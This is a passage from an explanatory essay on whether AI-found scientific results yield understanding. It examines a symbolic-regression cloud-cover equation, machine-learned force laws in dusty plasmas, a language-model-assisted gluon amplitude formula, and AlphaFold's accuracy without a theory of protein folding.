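Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets because they are small, and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on a fixed ellipse at any time. A network that fits ellipses therefore has all it needs to predict these orbits. In terms of description length, adding the law of gravitation would lengthen the theory without reducing the errors. The ellipses contain evidence for the law, since Newton derived an inverse-square force from Kepler's laws, but the training task does not require that step. Similarly, the Othello network did not need the whole board to predict a legal move.

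The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* suggests that the public would probably accept predictions without understanding if the benefits came anyway, but it gives Vafa and colleagues' experiment as a reason not to give up on understanding too quickly. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune is another reason, since he could not have made it by fitting ellipses.

Adding physics to the training objective is one way to make a network learn more of it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 single-planet systems. They trained some of them to also output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. These had an average squared error in position of 0.14, compared with 1.08 for the others, although the others' results varied greatly from run to run. But constant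 angular momentum amounts to Kepler's second law, which holds for any force directed at the star, so it does not favour an inverse-square force.

Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test. Their best design for this test used positions relative to the star and an extra training target that linked changes inside the network to the planet's movement. After fine-tuning, the average cosine of the angle between the estimated and true forces was 0.54 (a cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees), up from 0.34 for the plain transformer. The design that predicted positions most accurately conserved angular momentum less well than a simpler one.

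Another way is to change the data so that ellipses are no longer enough. Liu recommends more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting a fixed curve fails but Newton's law still applies. Restoring the pulls between planets might not be enough. In our solar system, Jupiter's pull on Saturn is at most about half a per cent of the Sun's, and would take a few years to move Saturn by the width of one bin. Using three bodies of similar mass would help, because their paths generally fit no simple curve, whereas two such bodies would each still follow an ellipse around their common centre of mass. Data that mixed planets with falling stones and passing spacecraft would also help, because a curve-fitter needs a new formula for each kind of motion, while Newton's law covers them all.

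Even then, a large network might learn a separate shortcut for each situation, as Vafa and colleagues suspect theirs did. Liu and colleagues trained only on single planets, and so did Christou and colleagues. Christou and colleagues also ran tests with several planets, but the planets in those tests did not affect one another's orbits.

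## New formulas found with AI: clouds, dusty plasma and gluon scattering

The researchers who searched planetary data for Newton's law could check their results against the known answer. A team looking for something new needs other reasons to believe its result and must also work out what the result means. Between 2023 and 2026, three teams did this with an equation for cloud cover, measurements of the forces in a dusty plasma, and a formula for gluon scattering.

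### An equation for cloud cover

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, usually 50 to 100 km wide. Many clouds are much smaller, so the model uses each box's average conditions to estimate how much of it they cover. The ICON climate model uses a formula that Sundqvist and colleagues published in 1989, which depends almost entirely on relative humidity. It gives no cloud below a threshold humidity and increasing cover above it. Xu and Randall's 1996 formula also uses the amount of cloud water and ice.

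In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues used symbolic regression to look for a better formula for cloud cover. Their data came from two 40-day global weather simulations on a 2.5-km grid, fine enough to simulate storms directly. They averaged the results over boxes about 80 km wide, for which they knew the true cloud cover.

The researchers started with 24 possible inputs. PySR can use only five or six, so they first used neural networks to rank them, starting with no inputs and adding the one that most improved the predictions at each step. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the rate at which humidity changes with height. PySR and a second program then produced about 600 equations. The researchers kept the equations that were accurate, interpretable and consistent with most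 of seven physical rules (for example, more humidity should never mean less cloud), and picked one to analyse.

For a box that contains some cloud water or ice, the equation gives the covered fraction as C = I₁ + I₂ + I₃. With rounded coefficients, the three parts are

I₁ = 0.44 + 1.16h − 0.0145t + 2.03h² + 0.00066t²h

I₂ = 0.20(G + 3)G²

I₃ = −1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

Here h is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, and t is the temperature minus its average of 257 K. G is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and w and i are the milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. A box with neither cloud water nor cloud ice gets no cloud.

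Each part has a physical meaning. I₁ increases cloud cover as humidity rises and usually reduces it as temperature rises. At average temperature, with plenty of cloud water and humidity that doesn't change with height, raising the humidity from 60 to 80 per cent raises the cover from 44 to 75 per cent. I₃ reduces the cover when there is little water or ice. With 1 mg of cloud water, the cover falls from 75 to 23 per cent, but with 1 mg of ice it falls only to 52 per cent. Grundner and colleagues attribute this difference to ice clouds usually forming high up, where air rising in storms spreads sideways.

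I₂ was harder to interpret. It peaks at G = −2, where humidity drops by 20 percentage points in 100 metres. When the researchers removed I₂, the errors grew most over the sea, about a kilometre up, where warmer air lay on top of cooler air. These are the conditions for marine stratocumulus, thin sheets of low cloud that coarse climate models tend to miss. ICON compensates by artificially raising the humidity in such places, and I₂ offers a less crude way to account for these clouds.

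But the evidence for this term is weaker than for the others. When the team refitted the equation to ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, they could drop I₂ without losing any accuracy. Grundner and colleagues also point out that the simulations that supplied the original data distort shallow clouds.

#### Accuracy and transfer

The equation has ten coefficients in this form, or eleven in the rescaled variables PySR used. Its R² was 0.94 on simulated weather held back from training. The table compares its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) with those of other models on the same data.

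| Model | Inputs or terms | Typical error, in percentage points of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear formula | up to 10 | 15.8 |
| Best polynomial | up to 10 | 13.8 |
| PySR equation | 5 | 10.2 |
| Neural network | 10 | 5.9 |
| Neural network | 24 | 5.5 |

Sundqvist's scheme did worse than linear formulas with the same number of parameters, even after the team retuned it on these data. After retuning, Xu and Randall's scheme did little more than set cloud cover equal to humidity wherever there was any water or ice.

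Grundner and colleagues are generous in calling the equation's performance comparable to that of neural networks. A network with the same five inputs reached an R² of 0.962, leaving about a third less of the variation unexplained than the equation did. The equation also underestimated the cover of thin, high cirrus clouds.

The equation adapted to ERA5 better than the networks did when there was very little new data. No model worked well on ERA5 without retuning, because ERA5 contains different amounts of cloud ice and water. The researchers retuned each model on a single column of air at a single moment, which has at most 27 readings. The equation's typical error over all of ERA5 was then about 12 points, compared with 14 for the best networks. This makes sense because the equation has ten coefficients to tune, far fewer than the networks' thousands of weights. With a year of readings from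 one column, the networks with five and six inputs overtook the equation.

The team could also correct the formula by hand. Cloud cover should not increase as the air gets drier, but at low humidity the h² term makes the predicted cover do so. The researchers set a derivative to zero to find the humidity below which this happens, about 32 per cent at average temperature, and used that humidity in the formula for any drier air. The 24-input network broke the same rule above 95 per cent humidity, and they thought a similar repair would be difficult. A reader can find remaining faults in the formula in the same way. At 24 °C and 90 per cent humidity, for example, the t²h term outweighs the −0.0145t term, so further warming slightly increases the predicted cover, which breaks another of the team's rules.

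An accurate formula can still make a climate model worse, because modellers have tuned the model's other parts to compensate for the old formula's errors. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model* (2025) therefore tested the new formula inside the ICON climate model. The paper reports that, after automatic retuning, the model simulated the climate of 1979 to 1999 with smaller cloud cover errors than the standard version. The formula has thus been put to practical use, though by the same lead researchers who found it.

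### Forces between dust particles in a plasma

A dusty plasma is a gas of ions and electrons with charged dust floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. The dust particles usually pick up negative charge and repel one another, but the surrounding plasma weakens the force with distance. Physicists approximate it as

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the distance between two particles and A is proportional to the product of their charges. The screening length λ sets how quickly the force fades. A common assumption is that λ depends only on the plasma. Another is that a particle's charge is proportional to its diameter, and therefore to the cube root of its mass.

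Theorists also expected the forces to be non-reciprocal, meaning that two particles do not push on each other equally hard. In laboratory plasmas, ions stream downwards past each particle and gather below it in a positively charged wake. The upper particle's wake attracts the lower particle much more strongly than the lower particle's wake affects the upper one. Newton's third law fails for the two particles taken alone because the plasma carries away some of the momentum.

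In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues measured these forces in experiments with 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an argon plasma. They tracked every sphere in three dimensions and used a magnet to keep the system moving, so the spheres passed one another at many distances. PNAS published the work in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

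#### What the team built into the model

The researchers assumed that each particle's horizontal acceleration is a sum of three parts:

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ

The first term is the push from every other particle j, divided by the mass of particle i. The second comes from the surroundings, such as electric fields and flowing ions, and the third is the drag from the gas on a particle moving at speed vᵢ. Three small neural networks calculated the pushes fᵢⱼ, the background force eᵢ and the drag coefficient γᵢ, one for each, and the team trained them together to match the measured accelerations.

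The team limited what each network could learn by choosing its inputs. The network for the pushes received two particles' heights and the horizontal distance between them, but not their positions in the horizontal plane. The push could therefore depend on height, as it should with wakes, but not on where the pair was in the plane. The networks also needed information about each particle's size. Heavier particles float lower, so the team used a particle's average height as a label for its size.

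Unlike Lemos and colleagues, the team did not build in Newton's third law, which would have hidden the main effect.

#### What they measured

When two nearly identical particles were close together horizontally but 0.15 mm apart in height, the upper one was pushed about twice as hard as the lower one. When the height difference was 0.3 mm, the lower particle was attracted to the upper one at some distances. At equal heights, the forces on the two particles were equal, as theory predicts.

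R² was above 0.99 in every experiment. Ilya Nemenman, one of the senior authors, told Emory University (2025) that the team could describe the forces with more than 99 per cent accuracy. But the R² is for the total acceleration, and Yu and colleagues note that a model can get the total right while dividing it wrongly among the three parts.

They checked the division by calculating each particle's mass in two ways. The first used the drag coefficient, which depends on a sphere's diameter and so gives its mass if the density is known. The second used the pushes. At equal heights the forces on two particles are equal, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much as the other, it has 1/2.6 of the mass. Particles of known size let the team convert these ratios into masses. The two estimates agreed well across all five experiments, which is good evidence for the division because they came from different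 networks.

The measured charges did not fit the cube-root rule. The team fitted

q ∝ mᵖ

in each experiment and found values of p from 0.30 to 0.80, where the rule gives 1/3. A particle with eight times the mass should carry twice the charge, but at p = 0.80 it would carry more than five times as much. The screening length also increased with particle size, and varied by almost a factor of three between pairs.

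Yu and colleagues checked whether the method itself could have caused these results by running it on a simulation in which the cube-root rule held and the screening length was the same for every pair. The method recovered the charges and masses well, so the departure from the cube-root rule is probably real. The result for screening length is harder to interpret, because the fitted λ also reflects the wakes and the formula for F visibly differs from the measured force at some distances. Researchers had already reported from an earlier experiment that the screening length grows with particle size.

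The team found that p rises with gas pressure, but the five experiments covered only three pressures. In an earlier conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, they had reported a single "new scaling law" with p = 0.74. They cannot explain the higher values, because collisions between ions and gas atoms, the obvious explanation, should push p below 1/3. Yu and Burton reported in another abstract that the model fails when the force between two particles depends on others nearby.

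According to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026), the work won one of six prizes that PNAS awards each year for outstanding papers. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026), which studies related effects, cites the work. The prize and the citation suggest that specialists take the measurements seriously, but neither is an independent replication.

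### A formula for gluon scattering

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate the probability that particles will interact in a given way. They can find the amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which represents one way the interaction could happen. The number of diagrams grows extremely fast with the number of particles, but the sum sometimes simplifies to a very short formula. In the best-known case, from 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor gave a one-term formula for tree-level amplitudes, which use only diagrams without loops. It applies to any number of gluons when two have negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity. Helicity is one of two possible spin orientations.

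Textbooks give a tree-level amplitude of zero when only one gluon has negative helicity. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarisation vector, and the amplitude is built from products of these vectors with each other and with momenta. For ordinary momenta, one can choose the vectors so that all their products with each other are zero. A nonzero term would then need n momenta, one to pair with each vector, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2, so every term vanishes.

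*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap in this argument. Physicists describe the momentum of a massless particle with two pairs of numbers, λ and λ̃. Guevara and colleagues call gluons half-collinear if their λ pairs are all proportional to one another. In that case, the convenient choice of vectors is impossible because some of the vectors become infinite, and the amplitude can then be nonzero.

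In ordinary spacetime, the λ̃ pairs would then have to be proportional too. The half-collinear case therefore requires complex momenta or Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two time and two space dimensions, so the formula does not describe a collision that an experiment could produce.

#### From 32 terms to a product

Guevara and colleagues give the amplitudes for up to six gluons in terms of signs. For two pairs a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), let sg(a, b) be +1 if a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Apart from standard factors, the amplitude for four gluons is

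A₄ = ½[sg(2,3) sg(4,1) + sg(1,2) sg(3,4)]

where each number stands for that gluon's λ̃ pair. The expression for five gluons has eight terms and the one for six has 32.

The expressions become much simpler if one gluon, number 1, comes in and decays into all the others. In that region, the general formula is

Aₙ = ∏ ½[sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2+…+m)]

with one factor for each m from 2 to n − 1. The second sign in each factor uses the sum of the pairs of gluons 2 to m. If the two signs in a factor agree, the factor is +1 or −1, and if they differ, it is 0. The amplitude is therefore zero unless the signs agree in every factor.

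In an example with four gluons, let gluon 2 be (1, 0) and gluon 3 be (1, 3). The four pairs must add up to zero, so choosing gluon 4 also fixes gluon 1.

| Gluon 4 | Gluon 1 | Factor for m = 2 | Factor for m = 3 | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (−3, −7) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 2) | (−3, −5) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (−3, −4) | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The longer expression for A₄ gives the same three values. For six gluons, the formula replaces 32 terms with four factors, and it has no adjustable constants.

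#### Proof and checks

The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up the diagrams. It splits the list of gluons into groups in every possible way and adds the contributions. In the decay region, any group of two or more gluons contributes zero. This leaves only the split in which each gluon is on its own, and its contribution is a product of terms of the form

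sg(y) × Θ(x/y)

where Θ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Each term equals ½[sg(y) + sg(x)], which is a factor of the formula.

The researchers checked the result by hand and tested it against other conditions that gluon amplitudes must satisfy. One of these conditions is Weinberg's soft theorem, which determines how the amplitude behaves as one gluon's energy goes to zero.

#### OpenAI's account and the physicists'

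According to OpenAI's post *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the human authors calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model, then simplified them, found a pattern and proposed the general formula. OpenAI says an internal version of GPT-5.2 then took about 12 hours to arrive at the same formula and prove it. The post's author, Alex Lupsasca, is one of the physicists on the paper and works for OpenAI.

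The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara had already suspected that the amplitude was not always zero. Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for it, but the three could not simplify it. They tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but Strominger says that it "just fumbled". When Lupsasca invited him to OpenAI, Strominger chose this problem because the group understood it well enough to state it clearly. After the models had finished, the physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper.

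The two accounts are compatible, but some of the credit remains unclear. In the paper, Guevara and colleagues credit GPT-5.2 Pro with conjecturing the general formula and the internal model with proving it. They do not say who simplified the cases up to six gluons, but OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Pro did. The simplification matters because the pattern is much easier to spot in the short forms. Neither OpenAI nor Guevara and colleagues say who thought of looking at the decay region, where the short forms hold.

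OpenAI also made the physics sound more surprising than it was. It announced that an interaction many physicists had ruled out "can in fact arise under specific conditions", but did not mention Klein space. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) describes the result more modestly. The amplitude still vanishes for ordinary momenta. Physicists had already conjectured that it could be nonzero in special cases, and the paper confirmed this.

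Lupsasca called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger told the Gazette that without the models, the group might have found a trick the next day or never. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a review by a rival company, called it "a genuinely new result" but questioned how far the method generalises.

Other physicists took up the formula within months. *N = 4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) extends it to a theory with more kinds of particle, and *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) recovers part of the amplitude by a calculation in curved spacetime. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) does the same kind of calculation for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The 44 terms for five gravitons reduce to a product of three short factors in one region.

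### How much the formulas explained

The neural networks' ranking of inputs had already shown that the change of humidity with height was useful, but only the cloud equation gave the shape of the dependence. The team could compare that shape, including the peak at −2, with measurements of real cloud layers. Recognising stratocumulus in the cubic polynomial I₂ still took people who knew about those clouds. The equation is a phenomenological law, and its mechanism comes from what meteorologists already knew.

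In the dusty plasma, the networks did not produce a formula. People supplied the equation of motion, the formula for the screened force and the cube-root rule, and the networks' measurements were accurate enough to show where the force formula and the cube-root rule go wrong. Justin Burton, an experimental physicist and the paper's other senior author, told Emory University that the method is "not a black box". This is true of the model's overall design, because each network calculates a quantity that physicists recognise. But inside each network the force is still a function spread over many weights, and nobody has replaced it with an equation that fits better than the old one.

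The gluon formula is by far the most compact of the three results, but it follows from equations for gluons that physicists have used for decades. It shortens a calculation within a known theory rather than replacing that theory. Physicists in the field often look for such formulas. The physics blog post *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), by 4 gravitons, explains that students often spend enormous amounts of time on this work, mostly as training, and occasionally find something that others can build on. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading theorist who was not an author of the paper, told OpenAI that he had long thought the task might be automatable. He values simple formulas because they can lead physicists to deeper structures that make the simplicity obvious.

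Nobody has yet found such a structure here. Guevara and colleagues write that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory "remains to be understood". They suggest that the new amplitudes may explain a mismatch in a restricted version of the theory, where the classical equations have very rich solutions but the previously known tree amplitudes were almost trivial, although the two should be equivalent.

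None of the three teams ran the test that Michie's highest grade requires, which is whether people who had studied the result could do more than people who had only the data. The gluon case comes closest, though unintentionally. The same physicists had been stuck with the long expression for months, and once they had the short formula, they could check it within a week. The extension to gravitons soon followed, but GPT-5.2 helped with that too, so it is hard to tell how much the physicists had learned from the formula and how much they still depended on the model.

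## AlphaFold: accurate protein structures without a theory of folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. AlphaFold predicts that shape very well, but nobody has extracted a short account of folding from it. The physicists who worked on gluon scattering, by contrast, ended up with a formula they could check by hand.

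### From a sequence to a structure

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, described AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous. Its main input is the protein's sequence, a string in an alphabet of 20 letters, one for each kind of amino acid. Its output is a set of atom positions, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. In outline, it works like this:

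1. The program searches databases for related sequences, such as the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table.
2. The network looks for positions in the table that change together. Suppose amino acids 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes number 20 bulkier, the protein may work badly until another mutation makes number 85 smaller. Two positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close in space.
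3. A second table has an entry for every pair of amino acids, and 48 layers of the network update both tables. The entry for i and j draws on the entries for i and k and for j and k, because three distances have to form a triangle. If i and j are each 5 ångströms from k, they can't be more than 10 from each other. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
4. The last part of the network converts the tables into atom positions. The program then feeds its results back in and repeats the process a few times.

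Training adjusted the weights until the outputs matched structures that experimenters had already worked out. Earlier programs also used paired mutations, but their predictions were far less accurate.

### The 2020 contest and the position in 2026

Every two years, teams in the CASP contest predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet released. A standard score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the protein chain lies close to its experimental position. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of the best scores passed 90 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 entered. At that level, the remaining differences between prediction and experiment are often no larger than the experimental uncertainty. On the contest's ranking score, AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 and the second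 team got 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work on AlphaFold 2.

Predictions for single proteins have improved little since, probably because there is little room left. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that for every target in the 2024 round, at least one team got the overall fold right. Most of the less accurate predictions were for proteins of 500 amino acids or more. Groups of proteins bound together are harder to predict, particularly antibodies attached to their targets. Predictions for RNA, a different kind of chain molecule, were nearly all poor unless a related structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer known RNA structures are available for training.

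Results from the 2026 round are due at a conference in December. Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in August 2026. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely done what it was built to do.

### Why a predicted shape is not a theory of folding

Knowing a protein's shape doesn't explain why that shape is stable or how the chain folds into it. Christian Anfinsen's experiments around 1960 showed that an unfolded protein can refold by itself, so its sequence must determine its shape. According to his principle, the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on the forces between the atoms and on their random thermal motion.

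This principle does not explain how the chain finds that shape. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all, at ten trillion a second, would take far longer than the age of the universe, yet many small proteins fold in under a second. A theory of folding would explain what guides the chain, including which parts form first and why some mutations make it misfold.

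AlphaFold was not trained to explain how a protein chain folds, and its internal steps don't seem to follow the chain's movements. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Match and Correct* that the intermediate structures in such predictors do not simulate folding. They also used linear probes on the layers of OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, to predict the distances between amino acids in the network's final structure. The probes' R² rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.83 by layer 18, hardly changed until layer 33 and then reached 0.93. Structures rebuilt from the predicted distances usually had the right overall fold by layer 9.

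Khire and colleagues also checked whether each set of three distances could form a triangle. Violations rose and fell twice through the network. The researchers suggest that the network alternates between using evolutionary information and correcting the geometry. But they saw a similar rise and fall when they shuffled the probes' errors among pairs at similar distances, so the pattern may partly reflect errors that grow and shrink for other reasons. Even if their suggestion is right, it describes the stages of a computation and doesn't give biologists a rule about proteins.

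### The case for a learned energy function

Some researchers think AlphaFold mostly recognises familiar folds from related sequences and then makes small adjustments. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that it has also learned something like an energy function. This function is a score that is best near the true structure and generally gets worse further away, not a physical energy in the strict sense.

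If AlphaFold has such a score, it should be able to rank structures without any related sequences. Roney and Ovchinnikov took 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are computer-generated structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and entered one decoy in the place meant for the known structure of a related protein. They removed the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains (the parts that differ between amino acids), so that these could not give the answer away. They then calculated

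score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output)

The first two factors are AlphaFold's confidence estimates. The third measures how closely AlphaFold's output matches the decoy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The average correlation between the decoys' ranking by this score and their true ranking was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network designed for the task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-written energy function. But without decoys or related sequences, AlphaFold's structures scored only 0.408 on average for similarity to the true ones. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that the network can recognise a good structure but needs related sequences to find one among the many possibilities.

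The result is unlikely to come from memorised proteins alone, because AlphaFold also outperformed every ranking method entered in the 2020 contest when tested on the contest's proteins. But good rankings could also come from many statistical regularities in what proteins look like. And if AlphaFold has learned an energy function, that function is spread over millions of weights. A chemist can look up the term for hydrogen bonds in Rosetta's function and see how a mutation changes it, whereas AlphaFold gives only the overall score.

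### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, also predict where small molecules such as drugs attach to a protein. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of these models by making changes that should stop a molecule from binding. The first example was ATP, which cells use to carry energy, in its pocket on the protein CDK2. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it there.

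The researchers changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and used each model to predict a new structure. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

| Change to the 11 amino acids | Time bound in simulation | Position of ATP in the four models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket |
| All replaced with glycine, the smallest | 42% | In the pocket, in much the same position |
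| All replaced with bulky phenylalanine | 0% | In or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping other atoms |
| Each replaced with a very different one | 0% | Still in the pocket |

The glycine test is weak evidence against the models, since ATP stayed bound for much of that simulation too. The phenylalanine test is much stronger evidence, because the bulky side chains should fill the pocket. In a wider test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in place after such changes in more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly before them. Its confidence scores did not reliably identify the failures.

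The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers gave ATP more and more positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved it partly out of the pocket. The researchers also added methyl groups to glucose to weaken its binding. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first methyl group, which they count as a correct response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81 per cent of the time and left only after a second was added, so Chai-1 probably responded too early.

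Masters and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the failures. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so changing 11 of them has little effect on which related proteins a database search finds. The models therefore receive nearly the same evolutionary information, which still indicates that the protein binds ATP.

These results don't contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov's. AlphaFold 2 ranked whole protein shapes without related sequences, whereas the newer models had to detect a local change despite related sequences that implied no change. A score can work well on shapes like those of natural proteins but fail on a pocket that evolution would never produce.

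The models also have trouble with less artificial cases. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that their accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data. Alphabet's drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, said in February 2026 that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of this kind. The system is proprietary (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*), so outsiders cannot easily repeat Masters and colleagues' tests on it.

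### Looking for concepts inside the network

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network that searches for recurring patterns in the first one's internal activity. Let h be the list of numbers at one layer. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of features f, none of them negative, and rebuilds h from them. Training lowers

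|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ĥ is the rebuilt list and λ sets how much the features cost. SciNet's bottleneck allowed only a few latent variables in total. A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features, but the penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one input.

This helps because a network can store more concepts than it has numbers. Suppose a layer has two numbers and represents three concepts, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. An activity equal to arrow A could mean that A is present at strength 1, or that A is present at strength 2 with B and C each at strength 1, because B and C together cancel one unit of A. The penalty is 1λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. People then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what it stands for.

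Elana Simon and James Zou did this in 2024 with ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids. They compared its features with the notes in Swiss-Prot, a protein database that biologists curate by hand. Many features matched known binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains, while far fewer of the network's individual units did. The model had learned patterns that biologists recognise without having them labelled in its training data.

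Neuroscientists have begun to use the method too. The Transmitter mentions a sparse autoencoder trained on a transformer that was trained on recordings of brain activity, and notes the irony of needing scientific models of scientific models. But a list of features is closer to a vocabulary than a theory. To get a theory of folding, someone would still have to find short rules that connect the features and then test them on new proteins.

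### The argument that folding has no compact theory

Perhaps there are no such rules to find. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that physics has so many short laws because many of its systems have separate scales, and that chemistry and biology often do not. Applied to folding, the argument goes as follows:

1. A compact law is possible when most details don't matter. The Earth's orbit depends on the Sun's mass but not on the currents inside the Sun.
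2. In some systems, small details change the large-scale result. Replacing one amino acid can make a protein misfold.
3. An accurate account of such a system has to deal with each of those details separately, so it must be long.
4. Protein folding is a system of this kind.

If all four premises hold, an accurate black-box predictor may be the best anyone can do.

The third premise is the weakest. Details can matter and still follow a short rule. Every planet's mass affects the motion of the others, but astronomers enter all the masses into one law. In the same way, a protein's sequence is an input to a theory of folding, so a long sequence does not require a long theory. Quantum mechanics already gives a compact theory of the forces between atoms, but nobody can work out a protein's shape from it by reasoning, and it is hard even with computers, much as with rule 30.

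AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the motion of every atom, so a shortcut exists. But it relies on databases of related sequences, which reflect millions of years of mutations that proteins survived. These databases therefore count toward its description length, along with the weights. An accurate theory need not be longer than the two combined, and it could be far shorter.

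### Four variables for the nerve impulse

Complicated parts do not always rule out a compact theory of the whole. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, a brief spike in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. The main one is

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is any current from outside. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a small leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the membrane lets sodium and potassium through. Each follows an equation of the form

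dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

with its own α and β. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again. A reader can see without calculating that a second spike will be hard to trigger until h recovers, which is the kind of insight de Regt and Dieks require.

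Hodgkin and Huxley fitted about twenty constants to measurements on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. A device held the voltage fixed, so they could measure the sodium and potassium currents without the feedback that produces a spike. They then let the voltage vary in the equations and calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. This was a demanding test, because they had not fitted the equations to travelling impulses.

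Sodium and potassium pass through channels that are folded proteins. The nerve impulse depends on the average behaviour of many channels, so most details of their structure affect it only through a few constants. A single protein's shape does not involve this kind of averaging, so the success of the equations for the nerve impulse is limited evidence that folding has a compact theory.

A theory can also be compact by leaving out the details of individual systems. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of spin glasses, disordered magnetic materials in which every sample is different. Giorgio Parisi's theory predicts properties that many such systems share, but not the direction of each atom's magnetism. Similarly, there might be a short theory of what guides a protein chain as it folds, even if no short formula gives every atom's position.

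### When a failed search counts as evidence

Failing to find a short theory doesn't prove that none exists, but it is evidence of that if the search method would probably have found one. Shalyt and colleagues propose testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, or training them only on physics from before general relativity to see whether they can reinvent its principles.

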